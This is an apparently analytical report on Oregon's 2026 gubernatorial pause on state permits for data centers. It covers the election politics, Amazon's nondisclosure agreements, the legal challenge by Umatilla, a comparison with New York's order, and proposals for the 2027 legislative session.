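Drazan repeatedly attacked Kotek for supporting the tax breaks. In September the two candidates announced within hours of each other that they favored a moratorium, and each then criticized the other for not acting sooner. Both criticisms have some basis. Kotek had backed the wider tax breaks, and her campaign said Drazan voted against the POWER Act. But a legislator can oppose an electricity law for many reasons, so that vote is weak evidence that Drazan favored data centers.

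Drazan's position differed from what most voters expected of a Republican. In DHM's July poll, 58 percent thought Democrats were more likely to call for a halt, and 17 percent said Republicans were. Most respondents also saw tax breaks for data centers as a Republican policy. DHM Research's *Oregonians Want Limits on Data Centers and AI* noted that voters tended to think only their own party shared their support for restrictions.

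### How the letter became public

Kotek had announced the state-land pause in a speech outside the Capitol, but she didn't announce the much stronger permit pause. She sent the letter to Feldon on Friday, 9 October, and the public learned of it the following Tuesday, when Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit based in La Grande, shared the news by email. Kotek and Drazan held their final debate that evening.

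In the days between, the governor's office publicized her support for immigrant communities and an executive order on health care costs, The Corvallis Advocate reported. For more than two months, Kotek had also declined the Oregon Capital Chronicle's requests to discuss data centers. Her reasons for not announcing the data center order are unclear. The order affected companies the same way whether or not she announced it, but her silence lends some support to Amazon's complaint that she acted abruptly.

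### The election

Polls showed a very close race. In late June, Drazan's pollsters had her ahead by 48 percent to 44, according to OPB's *Early signs suggest Oregon governor's race is competitive* (2026). The September survey for OPB put her ahead by one point. Two polls released on 8 October gave Kotek small leads. OPB's *2 new polls suggest Kotek may lead in Oregon governor's race* (2026) reports that she led by 46 to 44 in The Oregonian's poll and by 46 to 42 in one by her campaign. Campaigns choose which of their polls to release, so the OPB and Oregonian polls deserve more weight, and the leads in both were within the margin of error.

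All of these polls came before the permit pause became public, so they can't show whether it won or lost Kotek any votes. The pause may not have changed many votes, because the main worries in OPB's September survey were rising costs, high taxes, homelessness and poor leadership, and the two candidates had already taken the same side on a moratorium.

The pause runs for almost six months after the new governor's term starts in January 2027. Kotek imposed it by letter, and whoever holds the office can presumably end it the same way. Both candidates had endorsed a moratorium, so voters on 3 November were not choosing between halting data centers and letting them go ahead. But Drazan endorsed the idea a month before Kotek used DEQ's permits to carry it out, and that endorsement doesn't commit Drazan to keeping this particular order. In her letter, Kotek tied the pause to reforms in the 2027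 session "with my support."

Data centers seem to have mattered more in races closer to Hillsboro. In June, Willamette Week's *Data Center Backlash Decided an Oregon Senate Race in the Silicon Forest* (2026) credited them with deciding a state Senate race. After the November election, Brannan (2026), in *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co*, attributed progressives' win in Washington County to anger over data centers. Election returns don't record why people voted, so these explanations are hard to test. Still, the county result could outlast Kotek's order, because the new commissioners could adopt a real moratorium instead of the resolution that the outgoing board had agreed to draft.

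### Oregon Rural Action's case for three years

Oregon Rural Action wants a three-year statewide moratorium, about four times as long as the permit pause. Kaleb Lay, its policy director, welcomed Kotek's order but told OPB that pausing permits was not enough. Lay wants the Legislature to use the time to pass laws on data centers' water and electricity use and on the secrecy of their dealings with local governments.

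The group has some support in Salem. In August, Democratic lawmakers proposed their own three-year moratorium, limited to large data centers (Baumhardt, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon*). But Margaret Hoffmann, co-chair of Kotek's advisory committee, said that month that the committee would not recommend any moratorium because "that was not our charge," according to a Capital Chronicle article republished by the local news site Newsberg. At the same meeting, members treated data centers' water use as a minor problem and didn't discuss the nitrate pollution in eastern Oregon.

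The best argument for a longer halt is that new laws take time to implement. If lawmakers pass one in June 2027, state agencies may still have to write detailed rules, and companies could get permits under the old rules from July. A three-year moratorium would block those permits while agencies write the new rules.

The moratorium would also delay projects much longer than Kotek's pause. A company just starting an 18-month toxics review may lose no time under the pause, but under the moratorium it would finish the review and then wait another year and a half. Companies would have far more reason to build in another state, and towns that expect revenue from them would wait longer for it. Lawmakers could avoid some of this by ending the moratorium as soon as the new rules were ready.

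### Nondisclosure agreements with Amazon

On 17 November, Oregon Rural Action announced that its public records requests had turned up nondisclosure agreements between Amazon and nine local governments in Umatilla and Morrow counties. They include the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County, which less than a week earlier had asked a court to lift the permit pause. According to the group's press release, as reported by OPB, the agreements renew automatically every three years and remain binding for five years after either side ends them. A city that gave notice in December 2026 could be bound until December 2031.

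In one of the documents, a 2017 email, an Amazon representative declined to give Hermiston's city manager, Byron Smith, data on the company's wastewater unless the city signed an agreement that could stop officials from sharing the data with residents. The city needed the data because its sewers take water from data centers. Becky Davison, a Hermiston resident, said in the press release that Amazon was using such agreements to hide how much water it uses and how contaminated its wastewater is.

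Amazon didn't respond to OPB's request for comment before the article was published. The company has committed to stop using nondisclosure agreements, but that may not release governments from the ones they have already signed.

The confidentiality agreements harm residents because they can't easily check what their officials tell them about the industry's costs and benefits, including the claims the city and county are now making in court. The agreements aren't evidence that Amazon has polluted anything or that officials got a bad deal. Companies often want to protect their plans from competitors, and a town may have to accept confidentiality to be considered for a project at all.

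Amazon has also worked hard to get to know local officials. Kelly Doherty had been a Port of Morrow commissioner for less than a month in 2023 when an Amazon representative wrote to congratulate her and offered to introduce her to two executives, OPB reported. The same two executives made the company's case to legislators in Salem in September 2026. Amazon has been sponsoring more events in eastern Oregon, and in early October it pledged $1 billion as part of its effort to improve its image.

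### Residents and workers who support the industry

In DHM's July poll, about a quarter of voters opposed a halt, and 21 percent had a positive impression of data centers. Some of the industry's most committed supporters are officials in towns that had lost other employers. Steve Forrester, Prineville's city manager, told the advisory committee that unemployment there reached 20 percent after the timber mills closed and fell to 6 percent after Facebook's data centers arrived in 2010. The country was also recovering from a recession in those years, so data centers can't account for all of the improvement.

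Dan Dorran, the Umatilla County commissioner on the committee, made a similar case about training. He and officials from Blue Mountain Community College said technology companies were hiring trade-program students before they graduated.

Three unions sided with the industry in July by opposing Hillsboro's moratorium. It is unclear whether they have taken a position on the permit pause. Construction workers have the most immediate reason to object to the pause.

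Ordinary residents who support data centers are harder to find in the public record, and in some of the most affected towns, so are residents who oppose them. Few people came when Umatilla's council declared its emergency. Two of them raised concerns about data centers and one supported the declaration.

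## Defending the pause in court

In August 2026, the Oregon Governor's Office said the state had no authority to impose a statewide moratorium. Two months later, Kotek ordered the permit pause, and her office told OPB that it was within DEQ's "administrative authority." Her opponents can fairly ask her office to explain the difference between these two positions.

The two positions are consistent if "moratorium" means a general ban on building data centers, which only the Legislature could pass. On this reading, Kotek merely told DEQ to set one group of applications aside until July.

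That reading is reasonable, but it does little to help the state's case. An agency with too few staff can usually choose which applications to take first. DEQ can't justify the pause that way, since its staff still draft data center permits and stop only because the governor told them to. The statement from Kotek's office also refers to the agency's authority, not hers. Even if DEQ is allowed to hold back permits, Kotek may not have the power to make it do so. A judge will probably care more about these points than about what she said in August, because courts decide for themselves what the law allows.

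### The petition

The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County petitioned the circuit court, Oregon's trial court, on 11 November to order DEQ to resume processing data centers' permit applications. According to OPB, their lawyers call the pause a "categorical suspension" and argue that Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any of DEQ's rules, so the agency must keep judging each application on its merits.

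DEQ declined to comment on the petition, and the state's legal answer is not yet public. The October statement about administrative authority is the best indication of what the state will argue. News outlets had reported no hearing or ruling by early December.

Dan Dorran, who chairs the county's board of commissioners, sat on Kotek's advisory committee. Kotek justified the pause partly by the need to study that committee's recommendations, and Dorran's county is suing over the pause. This is awkward for both sides but doesn't affect whether the pause is lawful.

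The petitioners must also show that the pause harms them. In *Wyers v. Dressler* (1979), the Oregon Court of Appeals quoted the review statute of the time, which required a petition to state how the petitioner was "adversely affected or aggrieved." The city and county point to lost taxes and investment. That may be enough, but the air permit applications belong to data center companies, and OPB names no company among the petitioners. The city would have a more direct claim if it had applied to change its own wastewater permit to serve a data center, because Kotek's letter also stops those applications. It is unclear whether the city has applied.

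The petitioners may also have trouble finding an application that DEQ has stopped. DEQ stops work at the public comment stage, and the best-known draft permit at that stage is Amazon's in Boardman, in Morrow County, which OPB does not list as a party. If no project in Umatilla County has reached public comment, the state can argue that DEQ has not yet delayed anything there. The petitioners could reply that companies are already holding back because they know DEQ will stop them, but that is harder to prove than a delay to a finished draft permit.

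### Who directs DEQ

The Environmental Quality Commission, not the governor, appoints DEQ's director, who serves "at the pleasure of the commission," according to a statute quoted in a State of Oregon table of agency heads. The same table shows that the governor appoints the head of the Department of Energy, subject to Senate confirmation. DEQ's director administers the state's environmental laws "subject to policy direction" by the commission, according to *ORS 468.045*, as published on Public.Law.

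On a strict reading, Kotek wrote to the wrong office, because the commission sets DEQ's policy. Feldon could have treated the letter as a request, and Feldon's decision to obey it may not make the letter lawful.

But the governor has a good deal of control over the commission. She appoints its five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and can remove them before their terms end, under *ORS § 468.010*. Kotek appointed one current member, Ann Gravatt, whose term began in February 2026, according to Oregon DEQ. The state constitution also makes the governor the chief executive and requires her to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The state will probably argue that this role includes telling agencies how to do their work.

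Kotek has given similar instructions before. In July 2025 she told the Department of Land Conservation and Development to stop writing new rules for farm stands and reassess, according to *DLCD to postpone issuing proposed draft rules* (Oregon Governor's Office, 2025). That precedent helps the state's defense only a little, because when an agency stops drafting new rules, the old ones stay in force and nobody's application has to wait. In the permit pause, DEQ has stopped applying its existing rules to one industry.

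It is unclear whether the commission has discussed or endorsed the pause. If it has, the objection that Kotek bypassed it would mostly disappear, but the petitioners' complaint that nobody changed the rules would remain.

#### Suspending the law

Under Article I, section 22 of Oregon's constitution, only the Legislature can authorize the suspension of a law. OPB's article on the petition doesn't mention this clause, but the phrase "categorical suspension" would fit an argument based on it. The state could answer that the permit laws are still operating, since DEQ accepts and reviews applications and drafts permits, though that answer is weaker against a company whose draft is finished.

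Oregon's emergency law is the only place where the Legislature has authorized governors to suspend agency rules. It applies when a governor has declared a state of emergency and the rules would hinder the response. Kotek declared an emergency in January 2025 over the Port of Morrow's wastewater, but no news report mentions a declaration behind the October letter, and it would be hard to justify one for an industry that has been growing for 20 years. The state therefore must find authority for the pause in DEQ's ordinary powers.

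### Whether DEQ has to decide

Those ordinary powers give DEQ a lot of discretion over what a permit contains. A statute reproduced by FindLaw lets the agency prescribe the application form and requires any permit issued to state how long it lasts and the conditions for meeting the commission's rules. The words "any permit issued" don't by themselves require DEQ to issue one.

DEQ has much less freedom in how it refuses an applicant. The director must approve the refusal, and DEQ must follow the procedure for a "contested case," according to Public.Law's *ORS 468.070*. A contested case resembles a small trial inside the agency, with notice, evidence and a written decision that the company can appeal. DEQ has not refused any applicants under the pause, so it has held no such hearings.

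The petitioners could argue that the pause has the effect of a refusal without the safeguards that come with one. But if a court agreed that a company had been refused, it might send the company to a DEQ hearing first, which would end the circuit court case. The petitioners may do better to argue that DEQ has made no decision.

#### Deadlines

Challengers to the pause would have a much easier case if DEQ had a fixed time to decide, as counties do. Oregon law generally gives a county 150 days to act on a land use application. After that, the applicant can ask a circuit court to order the county to approve the project, and the judge can do so unless approval would break the county's own land use rules. The developer made such a request in a Deschutes County case about a guest ranch, described by the Oregon Court of Appeals (2024).

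A recent federal case in Oregon shows how a deadline can help groups challenge an agency's delay. Renewable energy groups sued the Pentagon for not finishing its reviews of onshore wind farms, which it carries out to protect military operations. *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews* (Tamborrino, 2026) reports that on 6 August a judge temporarily forced the department to complete them. The judge found that the groups would probably succeed in showing that the Pentagon had violated its review deadlines, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*. The case arose under federal law and does not bind a state judge. As in the Umatilla petition, an agency had stopped work on a whole class of projects, but it is unclear whether the Umatilla petitioners can point to a deadline that DEQ has missed. If DEQ's rules set a processing time for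 air or wastewater permits, that could decide their case.

Federal law probably doesn't set a deadline that the pause would violate. The Clean Air Act gives a state 18 months to decide a complete Title V application and one year to decide a permit to build certain large new sources. DEQ lists no data centers among the state's major sources, so these deadlines would matter only for an application that took a campus over the threshold. Even then, DEQ might still meet the deadline after a 265-day pause.

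The Clean Water Act sets no comparable deadline for state permits. Both laws bar companies from polluting without the required permits and generally let states regulate more strictly than the federal minimum. The Environmental Protection Agency can take back a permit program that a state fails to run properly, but it seems very unlikely to do so over a nine-month halt for one industry while DEQ keeps issuing permits to everyone else.

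### When a policy has to be a rule

The petitioners' strongest argument is probably the one about rulemaking. Oregon agencies have to give public notice before they adopt, amend or repeal a rule, and they can't avoid this by calling the rule something else. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 183* (2025), the state's Administrative Procedures Act, defines a rule broadly as any agency "directive, standard, regulation or statement of general applicability" that sets policy or describes the agency's procedures.

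DEQ's practice fits that definition well. It applies to every data center rather than to a named company, carries out a policy, and changes what happens to an application after staff finish the draft. Nobody has reported that DEQ gave notice or took comments before the practice began.

The definition has several exceptions, and the state is likely to rely on two of them.

- **Executive orders of the governor.** Kotek's instruction came in a letter. Oregon's formal executive orders carry a number, and Chapter 183 has a provision for filing them. If the letter has no number and Kotek's office never filed it, the state would have to persuade the judge that any written instruction from a governor qualifies. Even then, the exception would cover Kotek's letter but perhaps not the procedure DEQ created to carry it out.
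- **Internal management directives.** An agency may tell its own staff how to work without adopting a rule, but only if the instruction does not "substantially affect the interests of the public." It is hard to see how an order that stops most large data centers could meet that condition. The governor's office has defended the pause as something the public expects, which makes it harder still to call it a purely internal matter.

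The executive order exception exempts a governor from the procedure for making rules, but it doesn't give her any power she lacked before. If Kotek has no authority to direct Feldon on permits, issuing a numbered order instead of a letter wouldn't give her that authority.

The petitioners' choice of court complicates the argument. Someone who wants a court to strike down an Oregon rule normally goes straight to the Court of Appeals. Umatilla and its county instead went to circuit court, arguing that DEQ must still follow the old rules because no one changed them. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2024) revived a related claim that a circuit court judge had dismissed. In that case, a man named Hayes argued that a state department had unlawfully failed to adopt a pollution plan for the Tillamook Bay watershed as a rule.

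DEQ could try to fix the problem by having the commission adopt the pause as a temporary rule. Agencies can adopt temporary rules quickly and without the usual notice if delay would cause serious harm, but the rules last at most 180 days. If the commission had adopted one on 9 October, it would have expired on 7 April, almost three months before the pause ends. One adopted in January could run until July. The commission would still have to explain why a rule about pollution permits should depend on the Legislature's calendar.

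### Oregon's moratorium law

If a city council had imposed this pause, the state's moratorium statute would have required it to show a compelling need and adopt findings, and would have limited the pause to 120 days at first. Kotek's pause runs for 265 days, and no news report mentions such findings.

The statute restricts cities, counties and special districts, such as water or sewer districts. DEQ is none of these, so the petitioners probably can't win by showing that the pause fails the compelling need test. The pause would otherwise closely fit the statute's definition of a moratorium, which includes a practice of delaying or stopping permits needed to build.

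The statute doesn't help Kotek either, because it sets out how local governments may use a power they have and gives the state no equivalent power. The petitioners can argue that a Legislature that strictly limited short local moratoriums is unlikely to have let the governor order a longer statewide one without any findings. That inference is reasonable, but a judge who found authority for the pause in DEQ's own statutes wouldn't need to draw it.

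Clackamas County, south of Portland, planned a vote on a moratorium in August although officials knew of only one data center there and had received no applications for another, according to OPB's *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* (2026). A county in that position may struggle to show a compelling need, even though a local moratorium would have a clear basis in statute. There are plainly projects for Kotek's pause to stop, but its legal basis is uncertain.

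### What a judge could order

The petition's demand that DEQ resume work matches a section of the Administrative Procedures Act on agencies that fail to act, though OPB does not name the statute the petitioners used. According to Public.Law's *ORS 183.490*, a court can intervene when an agency unlawfully refuses to act or decide, or takes unreasonably long to do so.

Unreasonable delay and unlawful refusal require different evidence. To show unreasonable delay, the petitioners would have to argue that DEQ has taken too long. DEQ can reply that it is still processing applications, that the pause has an end date, and that 265 days may not look extreme when a single toxics review can take 538. An unlawful refusal can happen on the first day, and DEQ has already said that it stops work on drafts once they reach public comment. The petitioners probably have a better case for unlawful refusal,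 provided they can show that DEQ's statutes or rules require it to continue that work.

Courts have read ORS 183.490 narrowly for 50 years, beginning with *Bay River, Inc. v. Environmental Quality Commission* (1976). After long negotiations, DEQ had denied Bay River sewage permits for a housing development in Lincoln County. The company asked for a hearing but sued before it took place, and a trial judge ordered DEQ to issue the permits. Chief Judge Schwab reversed the decision. He wrote that a circuit court can hear a complaint that DEQ is taking too long, but can only order the agency to "proceed with greater alacrity." He left it to DEQ to judge whether the soil could handle the sewage.

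The Oregon Court of Appeals (1977) added that a court may order an agency to use its discretion, or to meet obligations set by statute or by its own rules, but may not tell it what to decide. This helps Umatilla, whose lawyers rely on DEQ's unchanged rules, but it also limits what they can win. If a judge ordered DEQ to resume work on a data center's application, the agency would still have to hold the comment period, answer objections and decide, and it could add conditions or refuse the permit.

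The state may prefer a later case, *Mendieta v. Division of State Lands*. The division had been renewing expired leases for a year or less at a time while it waited for a new leasing policy, according to the Oregon Court of Appeals (1997). The leaseholders wanted 20-year terms but could not use ORS 183.490 to get them, because the statute does not let a court make an agency change an action it has already taken. Kotek's reason for the permit pause is much the same as the division's, since a new policy is coming and the state doesn't want to make long commitments before then. But the division made a decision on each lease and the leaseholders kept their land in the meantime, while a data center company waiting for a permit has no decision and nothing to use.

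#### Mandamus

When officials won't do their jobs, lawyers often seek a different remedy, a writ of mandamus, which is a court order to perform a legal duty. Oregon's mandamus statute, ORS 34.110, allows a court to make an official exercise judgment but not to dictate the result. It also rules out the writ when the person has another adequate remedy. Oregon courts have denied mandamus petitions because the Administrative Procedures Act already offered a remedy, even when the petitioners had tried that remedy and lost. If Umatilla had relied on mandamus alone, the state could have easily opposed the petition.

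#### Time

The pause had 232 days left when the city and county filed. A circuit judge could rule within that time, but an appeal could easily take longer. Once the pause ends, the state can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Oregon law lets courts rule on some expired government policies that are likely to recur and to end before a challenge reaches judgment, and a permit pause could qualify. A ruling after July would matter for a future governor considering a similar pause, but it would come too late for Umatilla's budget.

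Interim relief could therefore help the petitioners more than a final judgment. Under *ORS § 183.486*, a court that sends a case back to an agency can issue temporary orders to protect the parties and the public, and can order steps to repair the effects of action "wrongfully taken or withheld." For example, a temporary order to publish finished drafts for comment would save companies several weeks without requiring DEQ to issue any permits. It is unclear whether Umatilla has asked for such an order.

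### New York's order

New York had already paused state permits for data centers when Kotek wrote to DEQ. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026, the first such pause in the country, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*. Under the order, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must hold "discretionary" permits, which require the agency to use its judgment rather than only check that the applicant has met fixed requirements. These can include air, water, wetlands and stormwater permits.

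| | Oregon | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Letter to the agency's director | Numbered executive order |
| Minimum size | None reported | 50 megawatts of actual or possible consumption |
| Exemptions | None reported | Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care |
| Pending applications | Stop at public comment | Stop unless the agency had deemed them complete |
| Local permits | Not affected | Not affected |
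| End | 1 July 2027 | When a statewide environmental review is finished |

Hochul's order is more carefully drawn. It clearly exempts a hospital with a large server room, while DEQ's staff apparently have to decide whether Oregon's pause covers one. Its 50-megawatt threshold also ties the pause to its purpose, because New York had more than 12 gigawatts of data center projects waiting to connect to the grid.

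New York's pause is also tied to an existing law, the State Environmental Quality Review Act. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* explains that the pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service completes an industry-wide environmental impact statement under that act. New York agencies often have to wait for such a review before they approve a project. Oregon has no comparable general environmental review law. Kotek's pause depends instead on an advisory committee and a legislative session, neither of which has any formal role in DEQ's permits.

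Oregon's pause is better in one respect because it has an end date, while the New York order sets no deadline for the environmental review. The department must hold a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and publish a paper on large electricity users by 12 February 2027, but companies can't tell from those dates when permits will resume.

The order is more formal, but its legality is still unsettled. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists as open questions how far a governor can suspend permit processing and whether the order creates new requirements without formal rulemaking. Both questions would be familiar in Umatilla. The firm also asks whether companies that have already invested heavily have acquired a right to continue. In Oregon, that argument is probably weaker for a company that never had its permit, no matter how much it has spent on the application.

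New York's treatment of pending applications would have made the biggest practical difference in Oregon. Amazon's Boardman permit was already out for public comment when Kotek wrote her letter, so DEQ had presumably accepted the application as complete. Under a cutoff like Hochul's, DEQ could have gone on to decide on the permit, and the pause's opponents would have lost their clearest example of a company stopped near the end of the process.

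## Replacing the pause with law before July 2027

The permit pause ends on 1 July 2027, whether or not a court has ruled on it. The advisory committee delivered its recommendations on 2 December, and lawmakers will have about five months to act on them. But Oregon's constitution makes it almost impossible for the most popular change, a cut in tax breaks, to take effect before the pause ends.

### From September's questions to December's recommendations

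The committee originally had until mid-September to produce a cost-benefit analysis of data centers in Oregon. Kotek changed the assignment shortly before the deadline, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026). She told members to first summarize their findings for the public, then give her recommendations by the end of the year. The new deadline fell after the November election, so neither candidate for governor had to respond to specific recommendations during the campaign.

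On 10 September, the committee released "preliminary learnings and questions" with no distinct policy recommendations, but members seemed to agree that the state needed stronger oversight and one central source of information on data centers' water use, electricity use and tax breaks. They reported that companies were seeking sites for 31 data centers, eight of them hyperscale, and that about 9,000 acres were under consideration. Data centers now occupy a little more than 2,100 acres, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026).

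By then the committee had received more than 700 written comments and heard nine hours of testimony. About 90 percent of commenters opposed data centers, and their most common worry was the cost of electricity and other utilities. Most lived in the Portland area and few in the eastern counties, so the comments are weak evidence of opinion around Boardman or Umatilla. Some politicians were more positive about the industry. A July letter to the committee, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), acknowledged that data centers matter to national security and create good union jobs.

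The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's website lists no public meeting after 4 August, so members apparently settled their recommendations after public comments closed in October without meeting publicly again. The cost-benefit analysis would have helped lawmakers judge those recommendations, especially whether 50 percent is the right cut in tax breaks.

### Tax breaks

McNamara reported that the committee wants to cut current tax incentives by 50 percent for all future data centers and limit how long the incentives last and what they cover. Local governments could use the remaining incentives to negotiate for community benefits. The Portland Focal instead describes the proposal as halving the number of years an exemption lasts. McNamara's account is probably more reliable because she cites page numbers in the committee's report.

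Data centers with a tax break would also pay a school support fee of 30 percent, the top of the range that districts charge today. McNamara applies the 30 percent to all the property tax a company would owe without an incentive, and the Focal applies it only to the tax that the company avoids. For a data center that would otherwise owe $10 million a year, the difference is $1.5 million:

| Terms | Property tax | School fee | Total per year |
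|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption, as in today's long-term rural program | None on the exempt property | $1.5 million to $3 million | $1.5 million to $3 million |
| Half exemption, fee on the tax avoided | $5 million | $1.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Half exemption, fee on all tax otherwise owed | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million |

These totals leave out community service fees and other local payments.

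The committee also proposes ending the exemption for replacement computers, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026). This could matter more than the 50 percent cut, because companies replace servers every few years and may never pay property tax on any of them under a 15-year exemption.

Suppose $7 million of the $10 million is tax on servers, the company replaces them every five years, and values stay constant. Over 15 years the full tax would be $150 million. A half exemption on everything would save the company $75 million. If it applied only to the building and the first set of servers, it would save $40 million, about a quarter of what a full exemption would save.

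Local governments and county assessors would presumably administer the smaller exemptions, as they do the current ones. Sam Diaz, executive director of 1000 Friends of Oregon, urged lawmakers to end the tax breaks entirely and spend the money on public infrastructure such as high-speed rail. Lawmakers largely agree on ending the breaks, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026), so the Legislature may be harder on the industry than the committee was. Towns in eastern Oregon, where officials trade exemptions for water works and fire equipment, have the most to lose.

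### Nondisclosure agreements and hidden owners

The committee would prohibit public bodies and officials from signing nondisclosure agreements that conceal a project's effects on public resources. McNamara's wording is narrower than a complete ban, so a city could probably still agree to keep a server design confidential, but not the amount of water the building will use.

Companies would also have to name their ultimate parent and its headquarters in permit applications, land use filings and requests for tax breaks. Salem residents would then not have to work out who was behind an application from a company called Alderstone. This rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because an agency could treat an application without the parent's name as incomplete. The ban on secrecy agreements would be harder to enforce, since outsiders often learn of an agreement only through a records request.

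A ban on new agreements would not necessarily release the nine local governments in Umatilla and Morrow counties from the agreements they have already signed with Amazon. The Legislature would have to deal with existing contracts separately, and Oregon's constitution restricts laws that impair them.

Some local officials may object, because such agreements are standard in economic development. The industry long opposed reporting its power and water use but has signaled that it can accept doing so.

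### Clean electricity and diesel generators

New data centers would have to run on clean energy, and existing ones would have four years to switch. Large data centers would also have to help pay for grid upgrades and reduce their demand when the region is short of power. Oregon already imposes versions of these requirements on investor-owned utilities and their customers. The biggest change would be at consumer-owned utilities such as Umatilla Electric Cooperative, which the clean electricity law does not require to cut emissions.

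The effect depends on what counts as running on clean energy. If a company only has to match its use over a year, it can buy surplus wind power in spring to offset gas power it draws on a January night. Hourly matching would help the grid much more in a cold spell, but it costs more and requires storage. The Legislature would also have to decide who enforces the requirement, because the Public Utility Commission does not review the cooperative's rates or contracts.

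The committee would require backup generators to use renewable diesel by 2028 and would phase out diesel generators by 2029. Renewable diesel can greatly reduce the fuel's climate impact, but the engines would still emit nitrogen oxides, so the phase-out would do more for air quality. If it covers existing generators, it would remove the blackout risk around Boardman and Hermiston.

That deadline looks very hard to meet. Oregon's permitted campuses have 2,482 large generators, so companies would have to replace more than 80 a month between July 2027 and the end of 2029. Several lawmakers favor long-duration batteries instead, but a blackout could outlast the batteries. DEQ could enforce a phase-out through its air permits. The Focal expects companies to strongly resist mandates they consider unrealistic, and the phase-out may be the easiest to attack.

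### Water reporting

Each data center would report monthly how much water it takes in, consumes and returns as wastewater, along with long-term forecasts of its demand. Unlike an annual total, monthly figures would show the summer peak in water use.

The proposal follows from the committee's September view that water quantity is a bigger issue than water quality. Environmental and community groups disagree and worry about contaminants in the discharge, including long-lasting industrial compounds known as forever chemicals. Lawmakers could address this concern by requiring tests, and DEQ would be the obvious agency to collect the results.

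### Farmland and neighbors

The committee would keep data centers off the two most valuable classes of farmland. The Focal describes a related proposal for land near homes and schools differently in its two articles. One describes a 1,500-foot buffer, which would keep data centers out, and the other a 1,500-foot review zone, which might only require closer review.

A 1,500-foot buffer could severely limit where data centers can be built, though a review zone of the same size might not block any sites. A circle with that radius covers about 162 acres, roughly four times the size of a standard data center site, so a buffer around one farmhouse could block several possible sites.

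Cities and counties would apply these rules when they decide land use applications, and the Land Use Board of Appeals would hear disputes. Some county officials will probably object, including Morrow County's David Sykes, who wants counties to decide about private land. The farmland rule may also have less effect there than its supporters hope. Much of the soil around Boardman is sandy and needs irrigation, so the protection it gives would depend on how the law classifies irrigated land.

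Oregon cities and counties generally judge an application by the rules in force when the company first submitted it. A company can therefore apply for local approval during the permit pause and possibly avoid a farmland rule that lawmakers pass in June. The Legislature could prevent this by applying the new rule to pending applications.

### A state data center office

An industry-funded Oregon Data Center Office would accompany a public dashboard of the reported figures. The office would address the lack of central information that the committee itself ran into. McNamara and the Focal describe an office that monitors the industry but don't say whether it could fine a company that refuses to report. Without that power, it would have to rely on DEQ, the Public Utility Commission or local governments.

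### Dissent and the question of a moratorium

McNamara reports no dissent from the recommendations, not even from Dan Dorran, whose county had sued over the permit pause three weeks earlier. That doesn't prove all seven members supported every proposal.

The recommendations that McNamara and the Focal describe do not include a moratorium, and co-chair Margaret Hoffmann had indicated in August that they would not. In December she told the Focal that the state needed to send "a clear market signal" about what companies must do to build in Oregon, which suggests she expects more data centers on stricter terms.

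Co-chair Michael Jung said at the committee's first meeting that the governor would decide when and how to take the recommendations to agencies and the Legislature, according to a summary by the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee (2026). The members submitted their work on 2 December and presented it to legislators the next day.

### The bills for 2027

Kotek has promised to introduce a bill when the Legislature convenes in January. It would set requirements for water use, transparency, energy use and sources of electricity. By late November she had released no details. Lawmakers who met online with her staff that month to discuss legislation learned little about her plans, according to people who knew of the conversation.

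More than a dozen legislators, mostly Democrats, have drafted or supported plans of their own. Willy Chotzen, a Portland Democrat, is coordinating the proposals in the House. Besides measures similar to the committee's, they include:

- taxes on equipment purchases or on energy and water use;
- a ban on nondisclosure agreements for projects still in planning;
- a larger version of the program under which data centers pay for home energy efficiency and rooftop solar.

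Lamar Wise, another Portland Democrat, has a separate plan to "tax the crap out of data centers." The Data Center Coalition spent the fall running advertisements about the industry's economic contribution and commitment to sustainability.

These proposals overlap enough that some kind of law seems likely. Disclosure is the easiest part, because the industry has partly accepted it. Clean power and the replacement of diesel generators are more complicated, and lawmakers could spend months on the details.

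### Votes and dates

A bill needs a majority of all members in each chamber, or 31 votes in the House and 16 in the Senate. A bill to raise revenue must start in the House and needs three-fifths of each chamber, or 36 votes in the House and 18 in the Senate. New taxes on servers, electricity or water would need three-fifths. Cutting a tax exemption probably would not, since Oregon courts have distinguished ending an exemption from levying a tax.

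Tax bills also take longer to come into force. The Legislature can make most laws effective immediately by adding an emergency clause, but the constitution forbids that clause in laws regulating taxation or exemptions. Those laws can take effect no earlier than about 90 days after the session ends, so this year's House Bill 4084, passed in a session that ended in early March, took effect on 5 June.

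If the 2027 session begins on the day after Martin Luther King Jr. Day, as recent odd-year sessions have, the calendar looks like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2027 | The session opens |
| About 20 March | Kotek's 60-day goal for passing reforms |
| 27 June | The 160-day constitutional limit, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to extend the session by five days |
| 1 July | The permit pause and the state-land pause end |
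| Late September | New tax laws can take effect, and House Bill 4084's exclusion of new data centers from standard enterprise zones ends |

Kotek's 60-day goal would leave time to write rules before July, but some lawmakers expect the work to take much longer. She has not named taxes among the subjects of her bill. If she keeps taxes out, the bill can carry an emergency clause and take effect as soon as she signs it. A bill that combined tax cuts with permit conditions could not carry that clause.

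A law without an emergency clause is also open to a referendum. Opponents can collect signatures until the date the law would take effect, and if they collect enough, it is put on hold until a public vote. The vote could be as late as November 2028 unless the Legislature sets an earlier election. The industry would probably struggle to win a vote on its own tax breaks, which most Oregonians oppose, but the delay could be worth a good deal to a company with a project ready to build.

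### What could happen to the waiting applications

If a company's draft air permit is ready for public comment in January 2027, the earliest date on which DEQ could move it forward varies by more than three years.

| Outcome | When the application could move forward |
|---|---|
| A law passes by 20 March and the governor ends the pause early | Late March 2027 |
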